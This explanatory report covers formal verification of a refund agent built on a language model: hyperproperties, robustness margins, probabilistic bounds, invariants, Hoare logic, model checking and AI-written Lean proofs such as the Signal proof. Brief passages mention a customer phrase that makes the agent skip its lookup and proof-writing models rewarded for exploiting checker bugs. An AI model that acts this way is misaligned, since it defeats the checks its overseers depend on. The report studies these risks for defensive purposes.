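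Combining liveness properties can produce such dead ends too. Alpern and Schneider prove that, if a system has at least two states, every property is the intersection of two liveness properties. Rule 1, for example, is the intersection of "rule 1 holds, or the agent ends up making only lookups forever" and "rule 1 holds, or the agent ends up making only verify calls forever". Any beginning can continue in a way that satisfies either property, but no trace can end in both ways, so a trace that satisfies both properties must satisfy rule 1. Gordon Plotkin, who proposed the topological account, was unhappy with their definition of liveness because the intersection of two liveness properties need not be a liveness property.

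### Rules that compare runs

Rule 4 requires that what a customer sees in a session not depend on other customers' records. Suppose the payment system handles refunds in order, and the agent tells each customer how long the payment will take. If another customer's reservation 8 is still booked, the agent announces five days. If that customer has cancelled and is waiting for a refund, it announces six. Each announcement is acceptable alone, but together they break rule 4, because the customer made the same requests both times and only the other customer's record differed.

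No set of acceptable traces can express this rule. Consider three agents:

| Agent | Announcement if reservation 8 is booked | Announcement if reservation 8 is cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Always five | five days | five days |
| Always six | six days | six days |
| Leaky | five days | six days |

The agents that always give the same answer comply with rule 4, so a set of acceptable traces would have to include all four of their traces. But the leaky agent's two traces are among those four, so that agent would comply as well.

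*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) solves this problem by judging the system's whole set of traces. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it if the system's set of traces is a member of the hyperproperty. Any ordinary property P can be expressed as the hyperproperty containing all subsets of P, because a system satisfies P exactly when all its traces lie in P.

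Rule 4 belongs to a family of security rules called non-interference. In Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer's version, removing all the commands of users with high clearance must not change what users with low clearance observe. In Clarkson and Schneider's formulation, for every trace of the system, the system must also have a trace with no secret inputs and the same public events. A related rule, observational determinism, is closer to rule 4. If two runs start out looking the same to a public user, they must continue to look the same to that user. For the refund agent, the starting point would have to include the customer's requests.

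The logic HyperLTL can state such rules directly. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, observe that LTL refers to only one trace at a time, and they add quantifiers over several traces. Rule 4 then becomes:

∀π ∀π′. (same screen in π and π′) W (different requests in π and π′)

For any two of the agent's traces, the customer's screen must stay the same until the customer's requests differ.

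Safety and liveness also apply to hyperproperties. For safety, the bad thing is a finite set of finite traces, and two traces are enough to show a violation of observational determinism. An engineer can therefore verify observational determinism by running two copies of the system side by side and checking an ordinary safety property of the pair. Schneider reports in *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)* that composing a system with itself also works for a larger class of hyperproperties, using existing TLA tools.

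A limit on the average over all runs is a different kind of hyperproperty. A requirement that the mean response time in each session be under one second is an ordinary property, because a single slow session violates it. If the requirement instead covers the mean over all sessions, it is a hyperproperty, because enough quick sessions can offset a slow one. Clarkson and Schneider classify it as a liveness hyperproperty, since any finite set of observations can be extended with enough quick sessions to satisfy it.

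#### Information leaks in agents that behave randomly

Observational determinism is too strict for an agent that picks its words at random, because two sessions may show different greetings even though the agent has never had access to anyone else's record. Generalised non-interference allows such variation, requiring only that for any two traces of the system there is a third with the secret inputs of one and the public events of the other. So anything a customer might see with one set of hidden records must also be possible with any other set.

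An agent that announces five or six days at random, whatever the state of reservation 8, satisfies this condition. An agent that announces five days 99% of the time when reservation 8 is booked and 1% of the time when it is cancelled also satisfies it, but the customer can then guess the state of reservation 8 with high confidence. The condition depends only on which traces are possible, so ruling out this leak requires comparing their probabilities.

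Removing some of a system's random choices can also create a leak. The leaky agent in the table is a restricted version of the agent that chooses five or six days at random, since the random agent can produce both of the leaky agent's traces. Clarkson and Schneider give a similar example, a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs are independent of the secret, but this stops being true if the system is restricted to always output the secret bit. Refinement, which replaces a description with a more detailed one that allows no new behaviour, preserves every ordinary property and every safety hyperproperty, but not generalised non-interference. A developer who proves that condition for a general description of an agent therefore has to check it again for the finished program.

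### How close a run came to a violation

The properties so far give a yes or no answer, so a session that refunds 95 and one that refunds 119 both satisfy rule 2. Signal temporal logic (STL) can also measure how far a session is from violating a property. It describes signals, which are numbers that vary over time, and its atoms compare a signal with a threshold. If paid is the total refunded so far, rule 2 becomes G (paid ≤ 120). STL's temporal operators can carry time limits, so F with the interval [0, 10] requires something to be true at some point within ten units of time.

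*Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL* (Donzé, Ferrère and Maler, 2013) defines a margin for every formula from the margins of its parts. The margin of "paid ≤ 120" at any moment is 120 − paid, following the rule for upper limits in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026). Negation reverses the sign of a margin. "And" takes the smaller of two margins and "or" the larger. "Always" takes the lowest margin over time, and "eventually" takes the highest.

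Suppose an agent refunds 40 on reservation 7 and then another 55. The refund total goes from 0 to 40 to 95, so the margins are 120, 80 and 25. The margin for "always" is the lowest of these, so the session satisfies rule 2 with a margin of 25. If another refund raised the total to 130, the margin would be −10.

Donzé and colleagues prove that a trace satisfies the formula if its margin is positive and violates it if the margin is negative. If the margin is zero, the trace may or may not satisfy the formula. For example, Trace A refunds exactly 120, so its margin is zero for both "paid ≤ 120" and "paid < 120", but it satisfies only the first.

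They also prove that if a trace satisfies the formula with a positive margin, so does every trace that always differs from it by less than that margin. With a margin of 25, the total could be wrong by any amount less than 25 at every moment without changing the verdict. *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (2021) describes this kind of distance as the amount of noise a signal can absorb before the verdict changes. The calculated margin may understate that amount. For example, "the total is at most 60 or at least 60" is true of every trace, so no amount of noise can change the verdict, but at a total of 59 the calculated margin is only 1.

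Margins give more information than a pass rate about an agent that behaves randomly. If a hundred test sessions all satisfy rule 2 but many of them peak at 119, the airline has reason to look more closely. Donzé and colleagues suggest that large margins in every sampled run can increase confidence in a system that nobody has tested completely.

That inference is stronger for a temperature, which changes gradually, than for refunds, which can jump. If an agent types an extra zero, a refund of 95 becomes 950, and a margin of 25 in earlier sessions gives no protection. The proof covers traces near the observed one, but the agent's next trace may be far from it. Margins also add little to rule 1, because a lookup either happened or did not. If one formula combines money with time, its margin is the smaller of two numbers in different units, so someone has to choose a common scale for the margin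 to be meaningful.

*Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) points out that STL cannot express how long a condition holds in total within an interval. For example, a rule might limit the total time a customer spends waiting across several pauses. The paper adds an operator that sums the time steps at which a condition is true and compares the sum with a threshold.

### How likely a violation is

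Some language-model agents will occasionally skip the lookup no matter how carefully a developer writes their instructions. The airline may then want to limit how often this happens. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) can state such limits. *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (2017) gives the example of asking whether an agent's chance of reaching an unsafe area within 10 steps is below 5%. For the refund agent, a limit on careless refunds could be:

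P≤0.01 [(¬lookup) U refund]

The formula in brackets describes a refund that comes before any lookup, and the prefix limits its probability to 1%.

*Probably Safe or Live* (Katoen, Song and Zhang, 2014) interprets such formulas over Markov chains, which describe a system by its states and the probability of each move between them. A state satisfies the formula if a run starting there has at most a 1% probability of matching the bracketed part. A single trace cannot satisfy or violate this limit. Trace B contains a careless refund, but the agent that produced it may issue such refunds in only one session out of a thousand, which is within the limit.

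The limit is therefore a property of the tree of all possible runs with their probabilities. Katoen and colleagues define safety and liveness for such trees and prove that every property of them is again the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. "At most 1%" is a safety property, because if the total exceeds 1%, it already does so in some finite part of the tree. To see why "below 1%" is not a safety property, suppose the chance of a careless refund is 0.5% at the agent's first opportunity, 0.25% at the next, and half as much each time after that. The total is exactly 1%, which violates "below 1%", but every finite part of the tree adds up to less.

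#### What a probability bound cannot rule out

A limit of 1% per session permits trace B. If sessions are independent and each has a 1% chance of a careless refund, the chance of at least one in 100 sessions is about 63%. The limit also does not account for the size of the loss, so an unchecked refund of 1 counts the same as one of 10,000.

An average over customers can hide a failure that is certain for some of them. If one customer in a hundred uses a phrase that always makes the agent skip the lookup, the overall chance of failure is 1%, but anyone who learns the phrase can cause the failure at will. A Markov decision process avoids this problem by leaving the customer's choices open. *Permissive Supervisor Synthesis for Markov Decision Processes through Learning* (2017) requires a bound to hold for every scheduler, meaning every way of making those choices. The refund agent's chance of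 skipping the lookup would then have to stay within 1% even when the customer picks the worst possible words.

A property can hold with probability 1 even though a violation is possible. Suppose that after a cancellation the agent pays with probability one half at each step until it has paid. It eventually pays with probability 1, but the trace in which it never pays is still possible and violates rule 3. A safety property in a Markov chain has no such exceptions if it holds with probability 1. Any violation would already be settled by some finite beginning of the trace, and every possible finite beginning has a probability above zero.

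All these calculations need probabilities, and nobody has a complete Markov chain for a large language model. Dantas and colleagues note that the randomness of these models breaks assumptions that classical verification relies on. Developers can estimate the chance of a violation from test sessions, and some monitors estimate it while the agent runs. But an agent that skips the lookup before a refund in 1% of sessions still has about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent tests without skipping it once. Even a much larger sample with no violations supports the bound only if the tested customers behave like the ones the agent will meet.

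## Proving a property from a specification

A proof starts from a description of the agent, and its conclusion covers every session that the description allows, regardless of the session's length or the amounts involved. Testing can't cover every session, so a careless refund could still occur after three hundred sessions without one, or even three million.

### Entailment and derivation

A specification T entails a formula φ, written T ⊨ φ, if φ is true wherever T is. One can establish this without checking every trace by giving a derivation, which is a finite list of formulas. Each formula in the list belongs to T, is an axiom of the logic, or follows from earlier lines by a rule. If the list ends in φ, it is a derivation of φ from T, written T ⊢ φ.

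The rules refer only to the shape of formulas. One of them allows anyone who has written φ to write ψ ∨ φ, for any ψ. That is enough to derive rule 1 from a total ban on refunds:

1. G ¬refund (the ban)
2. ((¬refund) U lookup) ∨ G ¬refund (from line 1)

Line 2 is rule 1, (¬refund) W lookup, written out in full. A program can check this derivation just by comparing strings of symbols, without using the meaning of "refund".

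A set of rules is sound if everything it derives from T is also entailed by T, and complete if it derives everything that T entails. Logicians prove soundness by checking that each rule derives only true formulas from true formulas, because any chain of such rules then does the same. The rule above meets this condition because ψ ∨ φ is true wherever φ is. A rule that derived G φ from F φ would not meet it, because "F refund" is true of trace A and "G refund" is not.

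Completeness is harder to obtain. In 1929 Kurt Gödel proved that first-order logic, the logic of "all", "some" and relations between things, has a sound and complete set of rules. Dov Gabbay, Pnueli and two colleagues gave one for LTL in 1980. But in 1931 Gödel proved that no sound system whose proofs a machine can check derives every truth about adding and multiplying whole numbers. Gödel's two theorems are compatible because the first is about what is true in every structure that satisfies the axioms, and the second is about what is true of the whole numbers. A program that multiplies may therefore have a property that a given proof system cannot prove. Rule 2 needs only addition, subtraction and comparison of whole cents. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that a set of axioms for these operations is enough to prove or disprove every statement that uses only them.

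Soundness is why manipulating symbols can establish facts about behaviour. Suppose an engineer writes a formula T that is true of all the agent's traces and derives rule 2 from it. By soundness, rule 2 is true of every trace that satisfies T, which includes every trace the agent can produce. The engineer still has to show that T describes the agent correctly, because the rules of logic can't establish that.

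Engineers also describe verification tools as sound or complete. A sound tool never approves a system that violates the property, and a complete one approves every system that satisfies it. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of language-model agents and found no approach that is sound and complete while also handling large problems, keeping the formulas tied to their intended meaning, and leaving the agent useful.

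### An inductive proof of rule 2

Rule 2 limits the total refunds on a reservation to the price the customer paid. Suppose the database keeps three numbers for each reservation: paid is the price, refunded is the total given back so far, and remaining is the amount the agent may still give back. (In the earlier refund machine, "paid" stood for the amount given back.)

- Start: paid ≥ 0, refunded = 0 and remaining = paid.
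- Refund(a): 0 ≤ a ≤ remaining, refunded′ = refunded + a and remaining′ = remaining − a.

The price never changes, and no other tool call affects the three numbers. The refund step compares `a` with `remaining` and doesn't use the price, so the agent obeys rule 2 only if `remaining` is correct.

Rule 2 holds if "refunded ≤ paid" is an invariant, a condition that holds in every state the agent can reach. A proof by induction must show that the condition holds at the start and that every step from a state where it holds leads to another state where it holds. The condition then holds after one step, therefore after two, and so on for a session of any length.

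The first part is easy, because refunded starts at 0. The second part fails:

| State | paid | refunded | remaining | refunded ≤ paid | remaining = paid − refunded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 120 | 0 | 120 | yes | yes |
| After Refund(100) | 120 | 100 | 20 | yes | yes |
| Hypothetical state | 120 | 100 | 100 | yes | no |
| Hypothetical state after Refund(50) | 120 | 150 | 50 | no | no |

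In the hypothetical state, refunded is within the price, and the machine permits a refund of 50, which brings the total to 150, above the price. The agent can never reach this state, because refunding 100 would have reduced remaining to 20. But the induction has to cover every state in which "refunded ≤ paid" holds, including those where remaining is wrong. The condition is an invariant, but it is not inductive, because its truth in one state doesn't guarantee its truth after the next step.

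The remedy is to prove more. Add the condition "remaining = paid − refunded" and prove both together.

- At the start, refunded = 0 ≤ paid, and remaining = paid = paid − 0.
- After a refund of a, refunded′ = refunded + a. Since a ≤ remaining, this is at most refunded + remaining, which equals refunded + (paid − refunded), or paid.
- After the same refund, remaining′ = remaining − a = (paid − refunded) − a = paid − (refunded + a) = paid − refunded′.
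- The other tool calls leave all three numbers alone.

Both conditions therefore hold in every reachable state, and rule 2 follows. The stronger claim is easier to prove because we can assume more about the state before each step.

The proof does not use the condition 0 ≤ a. Without it, a call to refund(7, −50) would set refunded to −50 and remaining to 170, and a further refund of 170 would bring refunded to exactly 120. Both conditions would still hold. But if the payment system ignores negative amounts, the customer would have received 170 for a ticket that cost 120. The check on the sign is needed to keep the refunded amount in the database equal to the money the airline has paid out.

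The list of steps must also be complete. If a clerk can correct the fare from 120 to 80 and leave `remaining` unchanged, the second condition fails and the proof no longer applies. Two simultaneous sessions can also refund too much if each reads a remaining balance of 120 before the other writes. Both pass the check, and the customer receives 240. The specification excludes this by treating a refund as a single indivisible step, so the real database must do the same.

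Lecture notes from MIT list this kind of discovery as an advantage of proof over testing, because a wrong assumption leaves an obligation that nobody can prove. Their example is Cedar, a system that Amazon's cloud division uses to decide who may access what. Its Lean proofs exposed bugs that testing had missed.

An invariant cannot prove rule 3, because no single state shows that a refund will come later. The usual method is to find a whole number that never goes below zero and falls with every step after the cancellation until the agent pays the refund. The number cannot fall forever, so the refund must come, provided that the agent keeps taking steps. There is no such number for a language model on its own, but the program around it could supply one by allowing ten more tool calls after a cancellation and then paying the refund itself.

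### The refund step as a Hoare triple

Hoare's 1969 method states the same step for program text. The triple {P} S {Q} means that if P is true before the code S runs, and S finishes, then Q is true afterwards. P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. For the refund code, the triple is:

{refunded ≤ paid ∧ remaining = paid − refunded ∧ 0 ≤ a ≤ remaining}

refunded := refunded + a; remaining := remaining − a

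{refunded ≤ paid ∧ remaining = paid − refunded}

Hoare's rule for assignments works backwards. For Q to be true after x := e, Q with e in place of x must be true before. Applying the rule to the second assignment gives "refunded ≤ paid ∧ remaining − a = paid − refunded". Applying it to the first then gives "refunded + a ≤ paid ∧ remaining − a = paid − (refunded + a)". The second half simplifies to remaining = paid − refunded, which the precondition contains. The first half follows because a ≤ remaining. This leaves only arithmetic, which is simple enough for an automatic solver.

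The invariant is false between the two assignments. During a refund of 100, refunded is briefly 100 while remaining is still 120. If the server crashes then and restarts from those values, the agent can pay out another 120. The triple does not rule this out, because it covers only code that finishes. A database transaction prevents the problem by saving both changes or neither.

The precondition also limits the guarantee. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*, about the company's encryption library, describes verification as covering all inputs that satisfy the stated preconditions. The airline's refund tool executes any call it receives, including refund(7, 500), which violates the precondition, so the triple guarantees nothing about that call. Suppose the airline rewrites the tool to do nothing unless 0 ≤ a ≤ remaining. The condition on a then moves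 from the precondition into the code, and the triple holds for every amount. Rule 2 now holds whatever refunds the language model requests, and the proof requires no description of the model.

### Refinement

A short description is easier to reason about than a finished program, so engineers often prove a property of the description and then show that the program refines it. A program C refines a description A if every trace of C is also a trace of A. If every trace of A is in the property P, so is every trace of C:

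traces(C) ⊆ traces(A) ⊆ P

This argument works for any property, so an agent that refines a description satisfying rules 1 to 3 satisfies them as well.

The program and the description usually have different variables. Suppose the airline's database stores each refund as a row and has no fields for refunded or remaining. An engineer can define refunded as the sum of the rows and remaining as the price minus that sum. A program step that checks the amount and adds a row of 50 then corresponds to Refund(50) in the description, and a step that writes to a log corresponds to no change. If every program step corresponds to either a permitted step or no change, the program cannot break rule 1 or rule 2. Rule 3 requires more, because a program that cancels a reservation and then writes to its log forever would pass this test. The engineer must also show that steps like these log writes end before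 the refund is due.

Refinement also preserves the strict version of rule 4 but can break the looser version for agents that behave randomly, as the leaky agent showed. Even the strict version can fail if the program reveals something that the description leaves out, such as time. Cryptographers avoid branches that depend on a secret key so that an attacker cannot learn the key by timing the code. Bernstein (2025), in *Fast, constant-time, correct*, reports a growing number of cases in which a compiler puts such branches into the machine code anyway. The output stays the same, so a proof about outputs still holds, but the running time may now depend on the key. An agent that answers more slowly when reservation 8 is in the refund queue would leak in the same way, even if the customer always saw the same text.

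### The proof of Signal's protocol code

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced a proof about the protocol that encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. The proof extends from the protocol's security goals down to machine instructions. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) credits it to AlphaProof Code, a system of language-model agents that write proofs in Lean. Lean is a programming language for mathematics and software whose kernel, a small program, checks every step of a proof.

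According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), researchers used several language models to turn Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every statement. Agents running on Gemini then wrote the proofs. Other agents audited the result and marked about one per cent of the codebase for people to look at again.

The proof is about the compiled 64-bit Arm code of libsignal, the library inside the Signal app, so any compiler bug that broke one of the proved properties would have made the proof fail. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that agents first defined in Lean what the processor's instructions do and how memory, system calls and Linux processes behave. About 1.2 million lines of Lean then went into the reasoning behind the protocol, and 5.3 million into showing that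 the compiled code matches it. The summary attached to Kohli and Chaudhuri's announcement gives a lower total, "over three million lines", possibly because it counts different files.

The project took four weeks, which DeepMind compares with the years that such work has taken expert teams. According to Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026), the researchers acknowledged that they had a head start because Signal had already verified smaller parts of the code. That earlier work was part of Signal Shot, a project run jointly by Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit that develops Lean. Google declined to reveal the cost, so people outside the company don't know how much computing the project required.

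To test whether the system could tell good code from bad, the researchers also put two real bugs, which Signal had fixed long before, back into a separate copy of the code. In both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. A failed attempt to prove the code secure would have been weaker evidence, since a proof can fail on correct code, as the attempt with "refunded ≤ paid" did. The test covered only two bugs, though, and the researchers chose ones they already knew about.

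Libnanews' *Signal* describes the limits of the result. The theorems cover how two phones establish a shared secret and how they keep changing keys afterwards, including protection before and after an attacker temporarily controls a device. The millions of lines depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine descriptions that Lean cannot check against anything else. The proof also assumes that the basic cryptographic components behave as their contracts require. It does not cover the rest of the app, so code elsewhere on the phone could copy messages after decryption without contradicting any theorem.

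Most of the human effort went into the specifications. Tom's Hardware quotes the technical paper's conclusion that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption* quotes Swarat Chaudhuri as seeing "a long distance to go" before the method can cover all the world's software.

### Other proofs written by language models

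Results on smaller programs suggest that the Signal proof is part of a wider change. In 2024 Chloe Loughridge and colleagues released DafnyBench, a collection of 782 programs in Dafny, a language with built-in preconditions and postconditions. They removed the hints that help Dafny's checker find a proof, mainly loop invariants and intermediate assertions, and asked language models to put them back. This is the same kind of work as finding "remaining = paid − refunded". The best model succeeded on about 68% of the programs.

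By October 2026 agents had proved every theorem in VeriContest, a more recent benchmark. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports a median of three minutes and about a dollar per proof. The benchmark's developers had identified writing proofs as the bottleneck for leading language models, but agents overcame this when they could read Lean's error messages and try again. The paper, from a group that verifies code for customers, lists reasons for caution. The benchmark supplies the specifications, whereas someone has to write them for a customer's code. Proofs of the same problems for another tool, Verus, were also public, although nobody had published Lean versions that the agents could simply have remembered.

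Production code takes more work. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes agents that proved about 5,100 theorems in 125,000 lines of Lean. The estimated cost was a few dollars per line of verified Rust code, though it varied widely with the algorithm and the language model. Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models had already overtaken, wrote most of the proofs. The proofs were wordier than human ones, but only 14 exceeded 500 lines.

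Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) go further in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* by letting their system, CryptoProver, write some of the specifications. It starts from contracts for the functions that other programs call and works out contracts for the internal functions. It produced a new proof of Curve25519-dalek, a library whose developers had needed three people and five months to verify it, and verified an encryption routine that nobody had verified before. Two members of the team also work at &Truth, a start-up that Cade Metz of the New York Times describes as building AI to verify software, so independent replication would be useful.

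Letting an AI system write internal contracts is less risky than letting it write the outermost ones. Each internal contract has to be proved before other proofs can rely on it, just as "remaining = paid − refunded" had to be, so a bad one makes the proof fail but cannot make a false conclusion pass. For the outermost contracts, a checker can confirm that the code meets them, but not that they express what people want.

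### Proofs that nobody reads

Long before computers could write such proofs, critics doubted that anyone should trust them. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that published mathematical proofs often contain mistakes. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to one another, simplify it and use the result elsewhere, which exposes serious errors. The critics argued that nobody does this for proofs of programs because they are too long and dull. They imagined a programmer who gives 300 lines of code to a verifier and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED".

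The imagined case's ratio of 67 lines of proof to each line of code was realistic. *SafeJIT* (2026), which presents a verified engine for translating programs into machine code as they run, reports about 485,000 lines of Lean for 6,500 lines of C, or about 75 to one. Some of this material is too long even for the agents to read. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), which concerns a compression library, a single generated definition can exceed 100,000 lines, and the agents are told not to look inside it.

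The main reply is that a kernel checks every line, however long the proof is. A person who trusts the kernel needs to read the theorem but can skip the proof. Mathematicians now also have to decide whether to trust a kernel. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's language model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for a person to check. Lean FRO ran the proof through the checker and declared "full confidence" in it a day later. A kernel can have bugs too, but programmers have written versions of Lean's in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them.

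This reply addresses the worry about hidden mistakes better than the rest of the 1979 argument. By reading and reusing a proof, mathematicians also learned why a theorem was true and whether it was the theorem they wanted, which they can't learn from a kernel's check. Mathematicians evidently still want an argument they can follow. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column, reported that a human proof of the Riemann hypothesis was emerging while mathematicians raced to verify the machine's. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns against assuming that formal code is free of sloppy work. The risk grows when language models write the proofs, because training that rewards every accepted proof would also reward one that exploits a bug in the kernel.

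De Millo and his colleagues also objected that real programs change constantly, and they saw no reason why verifying a modified program should be easier than verifying the original. The evidence from *SafeJIT* is mixed. Its developers compile each code generator as a separate function, so a change to one mostly requires rechecking that function's proof. But when they added optimisations to their first version, the proof grew faster than the code, from 45 lines of proof per line of C to 75. Agents that write proofs for a few dollars make this growth affordable, but somebody still has to decide whether the specification should change along with the program.

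### Programs as physical causes

James Fetzer's *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) makes a more basic objection, that proof can verify an algorithm but cannot guarantee what happens when a computer executes it. Fetzer argued that a proof shows a conclusion follows from premises about abstract objects such as numbers and algorithms, but a running program is a physical process, and only observation can show how a machine behaves.

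After the refund agent refunds 100 on a ticket that cost 120, the memory holds a remaining balance of 20, which is 0010100 in binary. If a fault flips the second digit from the left to 1, the balance becomes 52. The agent can then refund another 50, which brings the total to 150 and breaks Rule 2 even though the proof contains no mistake.

Fetzer is right about this, and a careful statement of the theorem already allows for it: if the machine matches its description, total refunds never exceed the price. Proofs differ in how much they assume about the machine. A proof about source code assumes that the compiler and the processor both work correctly. The Signal proof and *SafeJIT* start from machine code, so they still depend on the processor but not on the compiler. Engineers can test a description of a processor against real chips, and many proofs can then use that description. Fetzer's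 argument does count against slogans such as the one Bernstein quotes from an advertisement for libcrux, a verified cryptographic library, which offers "the highest level of assurance" that the code is "free of bugs". No proof about an abstract description can provide that assurance.

### Where the bugs in verified systems were

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research projects with machine-checked proofs about programs that run on several computers at once. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients.

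Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network, the disk and the operating system. Three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. None was in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. For each bug, the proof relied on a false assumption.

The refund agent also has a shim layer, the code that turns refund(7, 120) into a message to the payment system. If this code resends the message whenever a reply is slow, the customer may receive 240 while the database records a single refund of 120. Both conditions in the inductive proof would still be true. An engineer would find this fault sooner by testing the connection with slow replies than by rereading the proof.

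Fonseca's results are evidence that proof worked where the developers applied it, though three research prototypes are a small sample and a search can miss bugs. For the Signal proof, the results suggest spending the remaining effort on the 26,000 trusted lines, the contracts for the cryptographic components, and the code the app uses to call the library.

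## Checking compliance automatically

The proof of rule 2 worked only after someone noticed that the remaining balance always equals the price minus the refunds. Model checking, constraint solving, monitoring and testing don't require such an insight. An engineer supplies a rule and something to check it against, and a program returns a verdict. The verdicts differ widely in scope, since a "yes" from a model checker covers every session the agent could hold and one from a monitor covers a single session.

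### Model checking

In *Turing Lecture*, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis date model checking to 1981, when Clarke and Emerson in the United States and Sifakis in France independently published the founding papers. A model checker checks a description of a system against a formula. If some run of the description breaks the formula, the model checker returns that run as a counterexample.

Vardi and Wolper (1986), in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Automatic Program Verification*, based the check on automata. An automaton is a machine with a list of states that reads a trace call by call and may change state after each one. For any temporal formula, it is possible to construct an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that satisfy it. Rule 1, that the agent refunds a reservation only after looking it up, needs three states:

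| State | After lookup | After refund | After verify or cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not looked up | looked up | violated | not looked up |
| Looked up | looked up | looked up | looked up |
| Violated | violated | violated | violated |

The automaton starts in "not looked up", and a trace breaks rule 1 exactly when it takes the automaton to "violated".

The checker also needs a description of the agent. Suppose the agent's program has five states:

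- New: verify leads to "ready".
- Ready: lookup leads to "open".
- Open: another lookup changes nothing, and cancel leads to "cancelled".
- Cancelled: refund leads to "done".
- Done: the agent makes no more calls.

The checker runs the two machines side by side on the same calls. Each state of the agent can in principle occur with each state of the automaton, which gives 15 pairs, called the product. The checker explores the pairs it can reach from the start. Now suppose a developer adds a shortcut for customers in a hurry, so that in "ready" the agent may also cancel at once. The table lists the new pairs that the search finds at each step:

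| Number of calls | Without the shortcut | With the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | new, not looked up | new, not looked up |
| 1 | ready, not looked up | ready, not looked up |
| 2 | open, looked up | open, looked up; cancelled, not looked up |
| 3 | cancelled, looked up | cancelled, looked up; done, violated |
| 4 | done, looked up | (the search has stopped) |

Without the shortcut, the search ends after five pairs, none of which contains "violated", so the agent satisfies rule 1 in every session. Sessions can be any length because the agent may repeat the lookup any number of times, but each repetition leads to a pair the checker has already visited.

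With the shortcut, the checker reaches a violation after three calls and returns the path to it, which is trace B: verify, cancel, refund. The checker explores shorter paths first, so no shorter session breaks the rule. The agent is in "cancelled" in two of the pairs, and a refund breaks the rule only in the pair without a lookup.

No finite path can break Rule 3, which requires that a refund eventually follow every cancellation, so the checker looks for a loop instead. Suppose the agent may look up the reservation again while it waits for the payment system, so that lookup leads from "cancelled" back to "cancelled". The checker then returns a run that starts with verify, lookup and cancel and continues with lookups forever. Searching for loops is enough, because a machine with finitely many states that runs forever has to revisit one of them. The payment system may always recover eventually,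 but the checker can't use that fact unless the engineer adds it to the description.

#### What the two verdicts mean

A "yes" covers every run of the description. It carries over to the agent if the description allows everything the agent can do.

A "no" from the checker is certain only for the engineer's description of the program. If the real program offers the shortcut only when the record is already on the screen, and the engineer left that condition out, the counterexample is a false alarm because the agent can't produce it. Engineers usually replay the counterexample on the real program. If it doesn't occur there, they add the missing detail to the description and run the checker again.

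Nobody can write down the states of a large language model in this way, but an engineer can describe it as a system that can make any call at any moment. With the airline's unguarded tools, the checker then finds a counterexample: a single refund. If the refund tool blocks payment until a lookup has been made, the same check returns "yes", whatever calls the language model makes.

#### Cost and limits

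The search time is proportional to the size of the product, so it grows linearly with the size of the agent's description. It can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, because the automaton may need exponentially many states. Rules tend to be short, however, and in practice the number of states in the system is the bigger problem.

One session of the refund agent has five states. Ten simultaneous sessions have 5¹⁰ combined states, or nearly ten million, and twenty have about 95 trillion. Recording the refund on a 120 ticket to the cent multiplies the number of states in a single session by 12,001. This growth is called the state explosion problem. In *Model Checking*, Clarke describes his career as a "27-year Quest" to overcome it.

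To reduce the number of states the checker must examine individually, engineers can represent large sets of states by formulas instead of listing them. They can also leave out whatever the rule doesn't depend on, such as the amounts for rule 1. If two sessions don't affect each other, the checker can explore one order of their calls instead of every order. For two such sessions that each make the four calls of trace A, this means exploring one order instead of 70.

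Clarke restricts the method to systems that have finitely many states or a finite-state abstraction. A tool that checks arbitrary programs must sometimes run forever, give up or answer wrongly, even for rule 1. For any program p, we can build an agent that first runs p and then pays a refund without a lookup. This agent breaks rule 1 if and only if p finishes. An algorithm that decided rule 1 for every agent would therefore decide whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

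### Constraint solving on rules

This obstacle disappears if the language is too weak to express arbitrary programs. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (August 2026) announced a verifier for one such language, the Common Expression Language (CEL). Companies use CEL to write rules such as which requests a system should admit. Google deliberately left out the features that would make CEL a full programming language, and every expression finishes in time proportional to its size.

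The verifier translates a CEL expression into a formula and passes it to Z3, a solver that looks for values satisfying a set of constraints. One of Google's examples concerns ports, the numbers that direct network traffic to the right program on a machine. An engineer assumes that every request uses either a low port or a high one, and writes:

port > 1024 or port ≤ 80

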